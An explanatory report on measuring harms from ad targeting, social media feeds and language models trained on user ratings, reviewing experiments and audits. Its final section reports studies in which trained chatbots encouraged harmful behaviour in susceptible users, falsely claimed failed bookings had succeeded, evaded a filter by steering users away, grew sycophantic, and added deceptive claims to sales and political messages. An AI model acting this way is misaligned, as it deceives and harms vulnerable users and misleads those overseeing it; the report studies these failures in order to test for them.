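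On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. According to Smalley's *European Commission* (2026), the Commission faulted Meta for failing to properly assess the risk from scam advertisements or to reduce it. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

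### Gambling advertisements and people at risk

Gambling is a harder case than fraud because the product is legal and many customers enjoy it. The same EU law requires large platforms to publish a searchable library of advertisements showing whom each one reached. *Gambling adverts on social media reach 2.3 times more men than women* (Petrovskaya, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used Meta's library to study 411 advertisements by licensed betting companies in Ireland. Only 22 per cent were aimed at men alone and none at women alone, yet together the advertisements reached 12.7 million men's accounts and 5.5 million women's. These totals exceed Ireland's population because they count an account once for each advertisement that reached it.

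The headline ratio of 2.3 includes the advertisements aimed at men. Without them, the figure for men is 11.0 million, still about twice the figure for women. Irish men are more likely than women to gamble, so the software may be predicting interest correctly. Men aged 25 to 34 accounted for more of this reach than any other group, and they also have the country's highest rate of high-risk gambling, at 1.3 per cent. But the library sorts people only by traits such as age and gender, so it can't show whether the advertisements reached the high-risk gamblers in that group or the other men.

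There is better evidence on how gambling promotions affect people at risk, though it comes from emails, texts and app notifications, which don't go through an auction. For *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026) recruited regular Australian bettors, about half of whom scored as at least moderate-risk gamblers. They asked a randomly chosen group to opt out of all such messages and surveyed everyone every two days for two weeks. Those who opted out placed 23 per cent fewer bets, spent 39 per cent less and reported 67 per cent fewer harms, such as feeling distressed about their betting.

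The size of these effects is doubtful. The researchers excluded 151 people from the opt-out group because they never sent proof of opting out, which left only 96. Someone who contacts every betting company and forwards the confirmations may already be better at controlling their gambling, so the comparison is no longer fully random. The researchers also hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and the participants reported their own betting. A systematic review, *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?*, provides weaker evidence in the same direction. It reports that people already harmed by gambling are more likely to say that direct marketing led them to spend money they hadn't planned to.

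### How much targeting adds to persuasion

Finding a susceptible person is different from writing a message to suit her. Tailoring messages in this way became notorious when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica said it could target voters by personality. The most cited evidence for it is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which describes three Facebook campaigns that reached over 3.5 million people. The researchers inferred traits such as extraversion from the pages people had liked. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality got up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than ones that didn't. The absolute numbers were small, and the beauty campaign led to only 390 purchases after reaching about 3.1 million women.

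Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that Facebook had not assigned people to advertisements at random. Matz and colleagues chose the target audience for each advertisement, but Facebook's auction determined who in that audience saw it. The extraverts who saw the lively version may therefore have differed from those who saw the quiet one, for instance by being keener shoppers. Matz and colleagues replied that the platform's optimisation was very unlikely to explain their pattern of results. That may be right, but they couldn't observe the selection, and the 2019 audit later showed that changing only the picture can greatly alter who sees an advertisement. The Matz study is decent evidence that matched campaigns can sell more on Facebook, but much weaker evidence that the matched wording was the reason.

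Survey experiments avoid the problem because the researchers decide who sees what. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested a set of political messages and then used machine learning to predict which would work best on whom. When all the messages were about the same policy, choosing them this way was at least 70 per cent more persuasive on average than the alternatives, such as showing everyone the message that had tested best. However, most of the advantage appeared on only one of the two policies, and using more than one personal characteristic brought no detectable improvement. A campaign that knows only which party someone supports might get most of the benefit.

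Language models make it easy to write a separate message for each person, but this tailoring hasn't clearly made messages more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, some tailored to the reader's personal details. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

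These experiments are a reason to doubt that a personality profile gives an advertiser special power over voters. They are much less reassuring about who is shown an ad. The ad for the joint-pain pill has the same wording for everybody, and it does harm because the auction delivers it to the few people likely to believe it. An experiment that reports the average effect on a broad sample isn't designed to detect that harm.

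### What to request from the platform

An assessor should first count how many people in each group saw the advertisement and how many times it was shown to them, then compare both counts with the make-up of the audience that the advertiser allowed. Age and gender are easy to get, but for this problem it is more useful to group people by what they have done, such as clicking on similar advertisements, reporting a scam or asking to be excluded from gambling. Where the platform doesn't hold such data or can't lawfully use it, volunteers with a browser extension can supply some of it.

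The platform also has the estimated action rates, which it doesn't give to advertisers. Comparing the average rate for the people reached with the average for the whole allowed audience shows directly how selective the auction was. For the pill, these averages would be 4 per cent and 1.15 per cent. A police force that buys space in the same auctions should ask for this comparison too.

Repeat exposure needs its own figures, because averages hide it. If an advertisement appears 3,000 times to 1,000 people, the average is three each, but it might have appeared once to 900 of them and 21 times to the other 100. Facebook's *Bidding*, a guide for advertisers, offers them control over how often an advertisement appears to the same people, so the company very likely counts repeat appearances already. To test whether clicking on a suspicious advertisement leads to more scam advertisements, the platform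 could take everyone who clicks on one and, for a random half, ignore that click when ranking advertisements over the next month. Comparing what the two halves then see would show the click's effect.

Complaints are useful only if the platform reports how many it received as well as how many it upheld. According to a 2023 document that Reuters saw, Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid user reports about scam messages. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23 per cent broke its written rules. A fall in complaints may mean that there are fewer scams, or that the software has become better at finding people who don't recognise them.

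Finally, an assessor should ask for outcomes such as refunds, spending and account closures among the most exposed 1 per cent of users, alongside the average for all users. Heavy spenders see more advertisements partly because they were already spending, so a gap doesn't show that the advertising caused it. The platform can test whether it did by withholding the advertisements from a random part of that 1 per cent and comparing their spending with that of the others in the group.

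## Measuring what a feed does to its users

Withholding an advertisement from a random group shows what the advertisement does, and the same logic applies to a feed. To find out whether a feed changed a user, an assessor has to compare her with how she would have been on a different feed. Observing her alone isn't enough, because the feed responds to her clicks and also influences her later ones.

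Researchers use four main methods. Recording what a panel of volunteers sees or watches gives the weakest evidence of cause. It shows how common some kind of content is and who consumes it, but not whether the feed led them to it. Automated accounts, or bots, give stronger evidence by watching videos according to a rule and recording what the platform recommends. This shows how the software treats a given viewing history, but bots have no opinions or moods, so they can't show whether the software changes those of users.

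A browser extension can rearrange or hide posts in a volunteer's feed. If researchers choose at random whose feed to alter, any later difference between the groups that is too large for chance comes from the alteration. But extensions don't work in phone apps, and they mostly have to use posts that the platform has already picked. Randomised experiments on the platform itself avoid both limits and can include far more people. They usually need the operator's help, though, and the operator can change the software during the experiment.

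### YouTube and the rabbit hole

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two claims that critics have made about YouTube. The first is that the software creates filter bubbles, in which it keeps offering videos that agree with the viewer. The second is that it leads her into rabbit holes, in which the videos also become more extreme as she keeps watching.

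Some of the early evidence was observational. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Ribeiro and others of nearly 6 million people who commented on 349 YouTube channels. Those who commented on milder fringe channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones. But people who were already moving toward the far right would comment in the same order whatever YouTube recommended. The study also found no direct recommendations from mainstream news channels to alt-right ones.

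Researchers can use bots to separate the software's effect from that of users' own choices. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 new bot accounts, 60 for each of six political groups from far left to far right, and recorded what YouTube recommended after each video. All the accounts were set up as men aged 30 to 40. According to *Systematic review*, a survey of this research, most other audits started from a chosen video and didn't account for personalisation based on viewing history, so they couldn't show what YouTube would recommend to a particular kind of viewer.

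Audits have also differed on the direction of any bias. The 360-bot study found a lean to the left, while another study, in which real people followed set rules for clicking from their own accounts, found a lean to the centre-right for users of every ideology. A skewed feed does not prove that the software favours one side, since that side's videos may be more popular. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, which reports a Republican skew, addresses this by modelling what its bots would have seen if recommendations had depended only on views, likes and similar figures.

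A more basic problem was that most audits didn't compare the recommendations with what people would have watched anyway. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 120-video viewing histories from 125 people in a panel of 87,988 Americans. For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's own next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar.

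On average, the rule-following bots watched fewer partisan videos than the real users did, the opposite of what we would expect if the recommendations pushed people towards them. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

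This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube, at the time, pushed typical viewers to the extremes. It is weaker evidence that people's preferences were their own, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the gap between the person and the bots as the person's preference, which earlier recommendations may have helped to form. The histories also start in October 2021, so they can't show what YouTube did before it changed its recommendations in 2019.

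Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface to test whether recommendations change minds, and stocked it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, people watched a video and then chose up to four more. After each video, a slanted version offered three videos from the same side and one from the other, and a balanced version offered two from each. Sessions lasted about 23 minutes on average.

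The slant changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. It raised the liberal share of liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and cut the liberal share of conservatives' choices by 12. Policy opinions shifted detectably in only two of the comparisons, by 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The questions were sensitive enough to detect persuasion, because moderates who started with a liberal video ended up with different opinions from those who started with a conservative one. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the videos themselves and made some sequences steadily more extreme, again without a substantial effect. The results provide little evidence about the effects of months of viewing, or about subjects on which people have weaker opinions.

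### Experiments on Facebook

In its best-known experiment on its users, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people from 11 to 18 January 2012 to test whether emotions spread through posts. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes two treatment groups, each with its own control group. The software randomly blocked some posts containing positive words for one group and some containing negative words for the other. People who saw fewer positive posts went on to write slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse.

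The experiment measured the words people posted, which may not reflect how they felt. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. Also, with nearly 700,000 people, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

When the results came out in 2014, the public argued mostly about consent. The users did not know they were in an experiment, and the journal, PNAS, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that noted questions about informed consent and the chance to opt out. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reported a defence by the psychologist Tal Yarkoni, who thought talk of manipulation was overblown because the effect was small and platforms constantly make similar changes without asking. He was right that the effect was small. The frequency of such changes is a reason to measure their effects, but it doesn't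 answer the complaint about consent.

Meta's experiments during the 2020 US election used volunteers, and outside academics had the final say over the analysis. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which Facebook showed some of the 23,377 participants less content from friends, Pages and groups that shared their politics. Over three months, this content made up 36 per cent of what they saw, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. They saw less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. The results were precise enough to rule out average effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

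A second experiment replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. Political attitudes again did not measurably change. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports the same result for a third experiment, which removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of about 23,000 Facebook users for three months.

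Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, question the timing of the chronological-feed experiment because Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranked feed around the election, many of them meant to hold back false claims of voter fraud. The ranked feed was the control condition, so the baseline changed during the experiment. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent from election day.

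The original study reported that the ranked feed contained 41 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Suppose the chronological feed showed 100 such posts and the ranked feed 59. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's number by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, the feed would have shown about 78 without them, and its advantage would shrink from 41 per cent to 22. This calculation probably overstates the effect of the changes, because the experiment had been running for almost six weeks by election day and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. On these figures, the ranked feed still did better than the chronological one, but by less than readers of the original study would have thought.

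The finding on attitudes needs a similar qualification, because it comes from comparing a chronological feed with one ranked with unusual care. This is less of a problem for the like-minded experiment, because both of its groups had ranked feeds and any emergency change would have affected both.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiment tested what happens when people leave a ranked feed. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people join one. In 2023, X let users choose between its algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter were using the chronological feed beforehand.

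Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Of those who switched, 41 per cent took a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switchers were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. An index of all the questions on policy and current news moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not change. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions.

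Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts would have kept appearing in their feeds even if they had switched back. The researchers checked this by examining the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic one. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

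People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm, and statistical adjustment can't fully rule that out. Only about 1,200 participants were in the group that could switch the algorithm on, and most participants self-reported whether they had kept to their assigned feed. Still, the explanation fits the Meta result. An operator that turns its ranking off for a month and sees no change in attitudes hasn't shown that the ranking never had an effect.

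### Moving hostile posts up and down

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only users' exposure to certain political posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a manuscript that Science published in revised form in 2025. Their browser extension sent the posts in a user's X feed to a language model, which picked out political posts that expressed attitudes such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. For some users the extension pushed these posts far down the feed, and for others it added more of them. Each of the 1,256 participants took part for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension altered their feeds on the last seven.

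Afterwards, participants rated the other party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts rated them 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did, and those who had seen more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. Most participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their feed, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

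An average change of 2.1 degrees is what the researchers would have found if 21 people in every 100 had warmed by ten degrees and the other 79 hadn't changed. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true figure could be anywhere from one or two people in 100 to about 41. Piccardi and colleagues also equate the change with three years of the rise in partisan hostility in the United States. That sounds much more impressive, mainly because hostility has risen slowly, by about 0.7 degrees a year on their figures.

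Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 American users. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension gave some of these users one of five alternative rankings. One promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Another also demoted insults and outrage, and a third added news from reliable outlets. The other two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of each party and the other with posts that supporters of both parties would probably value.

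Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of hostility to the other party by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The effect is small, and hostility was one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned to test, so a replication would be useful. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The time they spent there changed too little to give an operator much reason to worry about its business. It fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X.

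### Wellbeing and compulsive use

A feed's effect on someone's mood while she is scrolling can differ from its effect on her health. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, moving hostile posts down the feed lowered anger by 5 points and sadness by almost 4 on a 100-point scale, as measured by short surveys in the feed. Neither effect was detectable in the survey at the end. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing from switching X's algorithm on or off, and Stray and colleagues found none from their five rankings.

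*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested an extension that hid rude and hateful posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit. The study followed 664 people for six weeks, and participants answered standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression before and after. Surprisingly, symptoms got worse by 0.15 standard deviations in the group with the cleaner feed, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points compared with the control group.

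Part of the control group had a similar share of harmless posts hidden at random, and their symptoms didn't change, so hiding posts in general didn't cause the harm. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations in the group with toxic posts hidden, and symptoms worsened more among people whose feeds were mostly posts from peers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that people also learn from a friend's angry post what their friends are talking about, and that hiding it cuts them off a little.

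I still wouldn't rely heavily on the exact figure. With a standard error of 0.05, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 or larger, and estimates near that limit tend to be too large. The experiment by Stray and colleagues, which shared some researchers and software with this one, included a ranking that moved toxic posts down without hiding them, and it found no overall change in wellbeing. So an operator shouldn't assume that a more polite feed makes its users feel better.

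Other research has tested the effect of having access to a platform at all. As Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues summarise it, leaving Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections improved people's wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, and leaving it before the 2020 election improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06. Facebook's arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. An assessor can't tell from such results whether the ranking is to blame. Facebook had no news feed until September 2006, so most of the harm to those students must have come from something else, such as comparing themselves with others.

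These experiments are little help with compulsive use, in which people keep scrolling although they want to stop, because they record time or activity and not whether the person wanted to be there. Suppose two users each spend 50 minutes a day on a feed, but one planned to spend 50 and the other 20. A new ranking that cuts both to 30 minutes takes 20 wanted minutes from the first and 20 unwanted ones from the second, but the operator's dashboard shows the same fall for both. To distinguish wanted from unwanted use, the operator has to ask people beforehand how long they want to spend, assign feeds at random, and compare how far each group exceeds its intended time. The operator could also count failed attempts to cut down, such as time limits that users set and then override.

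### Why the results differ

The experiments lasted from 23 minutes to six months. A short experiment can miss a change that builds slowly, as when a user gradually follows different accounts. It can also detect a change that soon fades, like the drop in anger among X users who saw fewer hostile posts. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users take about three months to adjust to a change in a platform. If they are right, a test of a few weeks ends while users are still adjusting, so it doesn't measure the final effect.

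Averages can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a feed moves one user in twenty by two standard deviations, an enormous change, and leaves everyone else alone. The average effect is then 0.1 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues had more than 23,000 participants and still could not have ruled out an effect of that size. They checked whether effects varied with ideology, political knowledge and similar traits, and found no significant differences, but a vulnerable minority may not share any trait the researchers recorded.

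Extreme videos on YouTube seem to follow this pattern. In *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul quotes researchers who warn that even low amplification can do damage across so many viewers over time. A random sample of ordinary size would contain very few of the viewers most at risk. Only 1.1 per cent of the histories in the sample Hosseinmardi and colleagues drew on were mainly far-right, so they heavily oversampled those histories.

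Experiments on individual users also leave the rest of the network unchanged, so they don't measure the effect Clementson describes on what people post. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted their rankings for all its users, because people who post would adapt. That is plausible, but some might adapt by wording their hostility so that the software doesn't detect it.

Some of the apparent conflict disappears when political opinions and hostility toward the other party are treated as separate outcomes. The X algorithm changed opinions about Ukraine and Trump without making people more hostile to the other party, but moving hostile posts within the feed did change hostility. An operator therefore can't cite a null result on hostility as evidence about opinions, or the reverse.

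### Choosing a design

The number of users needed depends on how small an effect would matter. For two groups of equal size, a common rule of thumb is

users per group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. This gives a study an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. For an effect of 0.15, that means about 700 people in each group, and for 0.03 about 18,000. Surveying the same people beforehand can reduce these numbers a good deal. A platform with a hundred million users might reasonably care about 0.03, and few outside researchers can recruit enough people to look for it.

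| Question | Suitable design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many users see this content, and who are they? | A panel of real users, with extra heavy users | Doesn't show what caused the exposure |
| Do recommendations go further than users' own choices? | Bots that copy real histories, then split | Bots can't be persuaded, and past recommendations may have shaped the histories |
| What does one kind of post do to people? | A browser extension, with a second group that loses random posts | Misses phone apps |
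| Does the ranking as a whole change people? | Random assignment on the platform, switching the ranking both on and off | The operator may change the feed midway |
| Does it affect health or compulsive use? | Random assignment for several months, with health questionnaires and users' own time goals | People drop out, and those who stay may differ |
| Does it change what everyone posts? | Launching a new ranking in some regions or languages before others | Regions differ, and posts cross borders |

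When an experiment isn't possible, a model can give a first estimate. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed in which users see only prominent accounts that they have retweeted before. Their engagement falls on average but spreads more evenly across those accounts. Because the simulated feed shows only these accounts, users can't discover and follow new ones, which mattered most in the X experiment.

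For any test on a live platform, the operator's log of ranking changes has to cover both groups. Bagchi and colleagues observe that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, although researchers now routinely register their plans before an experiment. Meta still hasn't made public the exact timing and effect of most of the 63 changes from 2020, so nobody outside the company can work out how much they altered the results.

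## Testing a language model trained to persuade or please

A feed only ranks existing posts, but a language model writes its own replies, so training can teach it behavior that nobody at the company asked for or has ever seen. Its answers to the same prompt vary, partly by chance, and some will be slightly more flattering or less accurate than others. If users rate those answers higher, training makes similar answers more common, and the next round of variation starts from there. Ratings, sales and votes don't come with reasons, so one won by a pleasant mistake counts as much as one won by a correct answer.

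Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list several reasons why user ratings mislead. People like replies that agree with them, they rate advice before they have experienced its consequences, and they often can't see what the software did for them. A few may reward bad behaviour on purpose. The researchers then tested what a model would learn from such ratings.

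### Training on simulated users

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in most of the test conversations. Other language models, rather than real people, played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. The updated model then talked to new simulated users, and the researchers repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

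Harmful conduct appeared within a few rounds in all four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy.** Users described a temptation such as drugs or theft and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them. It told a pharmacist that taking medicine from work to pay for gambling was "more like a temporary loan".
- **Bookings.** The booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, to talk users out of the trip, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened.
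- **Advice.** Users were wondering whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and more of them went ahead.
- **Politics.** The model already tended to agree with users, and it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme.

The set-up made some of this likely. In the advice conversations, for example, users who took the risk had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation higher. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, but argue that a few real users giving such ratings would be enough to produce the same result.

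Researchers split the users of a therapy chatbot into two groups. Most users gave harmful encouragement low ratings. The rest rated it highly, and the model was given background notes describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were in this susceptible group, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sound advice.

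The model also learned to target susceptible users from a less obvious clue. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both groups, the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the susceptible users even faster. In another version, the opening messages didn't differ between the groups, so the model had to infer each user's group from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully with 75 per cent of susceptible users and 20 per cent of the others.

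### Why an average misses the 2 per cent

Suppose 98 per cent of users rate honest replies 0.7 and manipulative ones 0, while the other 2 per cent rate honest replies 0.5 and manipulative ones 1. The average rating is then

- for honesty to everyone: (0.98 × 0.7) + (0.02 × 0.5) = 0.696
- for manipulation of everyone: (0.98 × 0) + (0.02 × 1) = 0.02
- for manipulation of the 2 per cent alone: (0.98 × 0.7) + (0.02 × 1) = 0.706

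A model that manipulates only the 2 per cent of users who are susceptible scores slightly higher on user satisfaction than an honest one, whereas a model that manipulated everyone would fail any test of user satisfaction. Training therefore favours selective manipulation, and the company sees a small improvement. Reading transcripts may not help much either, because a random sample of 100 conversations will include two with susceptible users on average, and 13 per cent of such samples will include none.

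Targeting helps the model only if it is accurate. Manipulating a susceptible user gains 0.5, but mistakenly manipulating an ordinary one loses 0.7, and there are 49 ordinary users for each susceptible one. Even a model that finds every susceptible user loses its advantage if it misjudges more than about 1.5 per cent of ordinary users. If susceptible users were this rare, an error rate of 20 per cent, as in the last follow-up, would lose far more than the targeting gained. An assessor should check what information the model has about a user before it replies, because a chatbot with access to months of conversations can target people much more accurately than one that sees a single message.

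### How fixes and standard tests fared

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety-training examples into each round of training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful replies in the therapy conversations. The examples did improve the model's scores on standard tests, so it looked safer than it was.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, another language model, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This filter often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But even though the researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the errors, the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

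Standard tests mostly missed the change. Two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language often gave the trained models about the same scores as before training. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. The sycophancy tests measure, for instance, whether a model changes a quiz answer when the user suggests a wrong one, but they don't include a gambler looking for permission to steal.

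The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When the researchers asked the trained model to reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence about intent.

This is an early result from a small model. The researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, but even the largest of these, about three times the size, is small by current standards. The conversations had only one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones was unstable, so the study provides little evidence about planning over many interactions.

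### Feedback from real users

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta have since trained a chatbot on feedback from real users (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). The feedback was a heart emoji, which users gave to about one reply in a thousand. The team trained one model to predict hearts and used its predictions to reward the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then assigned users at random to different versions. Giving hearts a weight of 0.1, against 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent, and raising the weight on hearts to 0.3 brought the increase to 28 per cent.

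The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. When the team optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot began to end messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often left a heart when a conversation ended warmly. The model that predicted hearts also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, since people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused a request.

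Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further in the one with the larger weight. Other models assigned these scores, so they don't show that anyone was harmed. But the experiment confirms with real users that a chatbot will shift towards whatever earns the reaction, even when other rewards are meant to prevent this.

The over-flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which also used real users' ratings, reached a much larger audience. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began withdrawing the update, a process that took about 24 hours.

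The most useful part of OpenAI's account for an assessor is the list of what the company hadn't tested. None of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process. The safety checks that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Its A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. Training had already rewarded the model for good ratings, so good ratings in the test offered little reassurance.

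OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B test results look good. It also reported that a chatbot's memory of the user sometimes made flattery worse, but had no evidence that this was common.

A developer can also cause the problem without using ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on replies they had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They tested the models on questions with known answers, on subjects such as medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average. The gap was 6.8 points for plain questions, 11 points when the question included a mistaken belief, and 11.9 points when the user sounded sad.

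The study used scripted questions, so it doesn't show what people did with the answers. Training two of the models on the same conversations to sound colder was a good control, and it caused little or no loss of accuracy. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed for most of the warm models, so a developer that checked only those scores would have missed the errors.

### Simulated customers, voters and jurors

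In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win customers, votes and engagement. The title is their name for competitive success gained by sacrificing safe and honest behaviour. The models wrote sales pitches for real electronic products, statements for real candidates and posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two messages at a time. In the simpler of two training methods, the models learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, they also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

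The table gives results for text feedback with this simulated audience. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50 per cent of contests against it. The last column gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

| Task | Model | Contests won | Flagged messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
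| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A news post changed the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

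The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look simpler than it was. The abstract reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method behind that sales gain raised deception by only 5.7 per cent. The largest increase, a 189 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, was from a baseline of fewer than two posts in a hundred. When El and Zou repeated the work with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits, misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections still rose on average, but election disinformation did not.

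In one test with people, participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent, close to the simulated result. So the gain in persuasion carried over to people, but the test didn't measure whether anyone was deceived. False claims probably explain little of the gain. If 2.6 per cent of the pitches were deceptive and all of them won because of the deception, that would account for only about 1.3 of the 6 percentage points above an even split.

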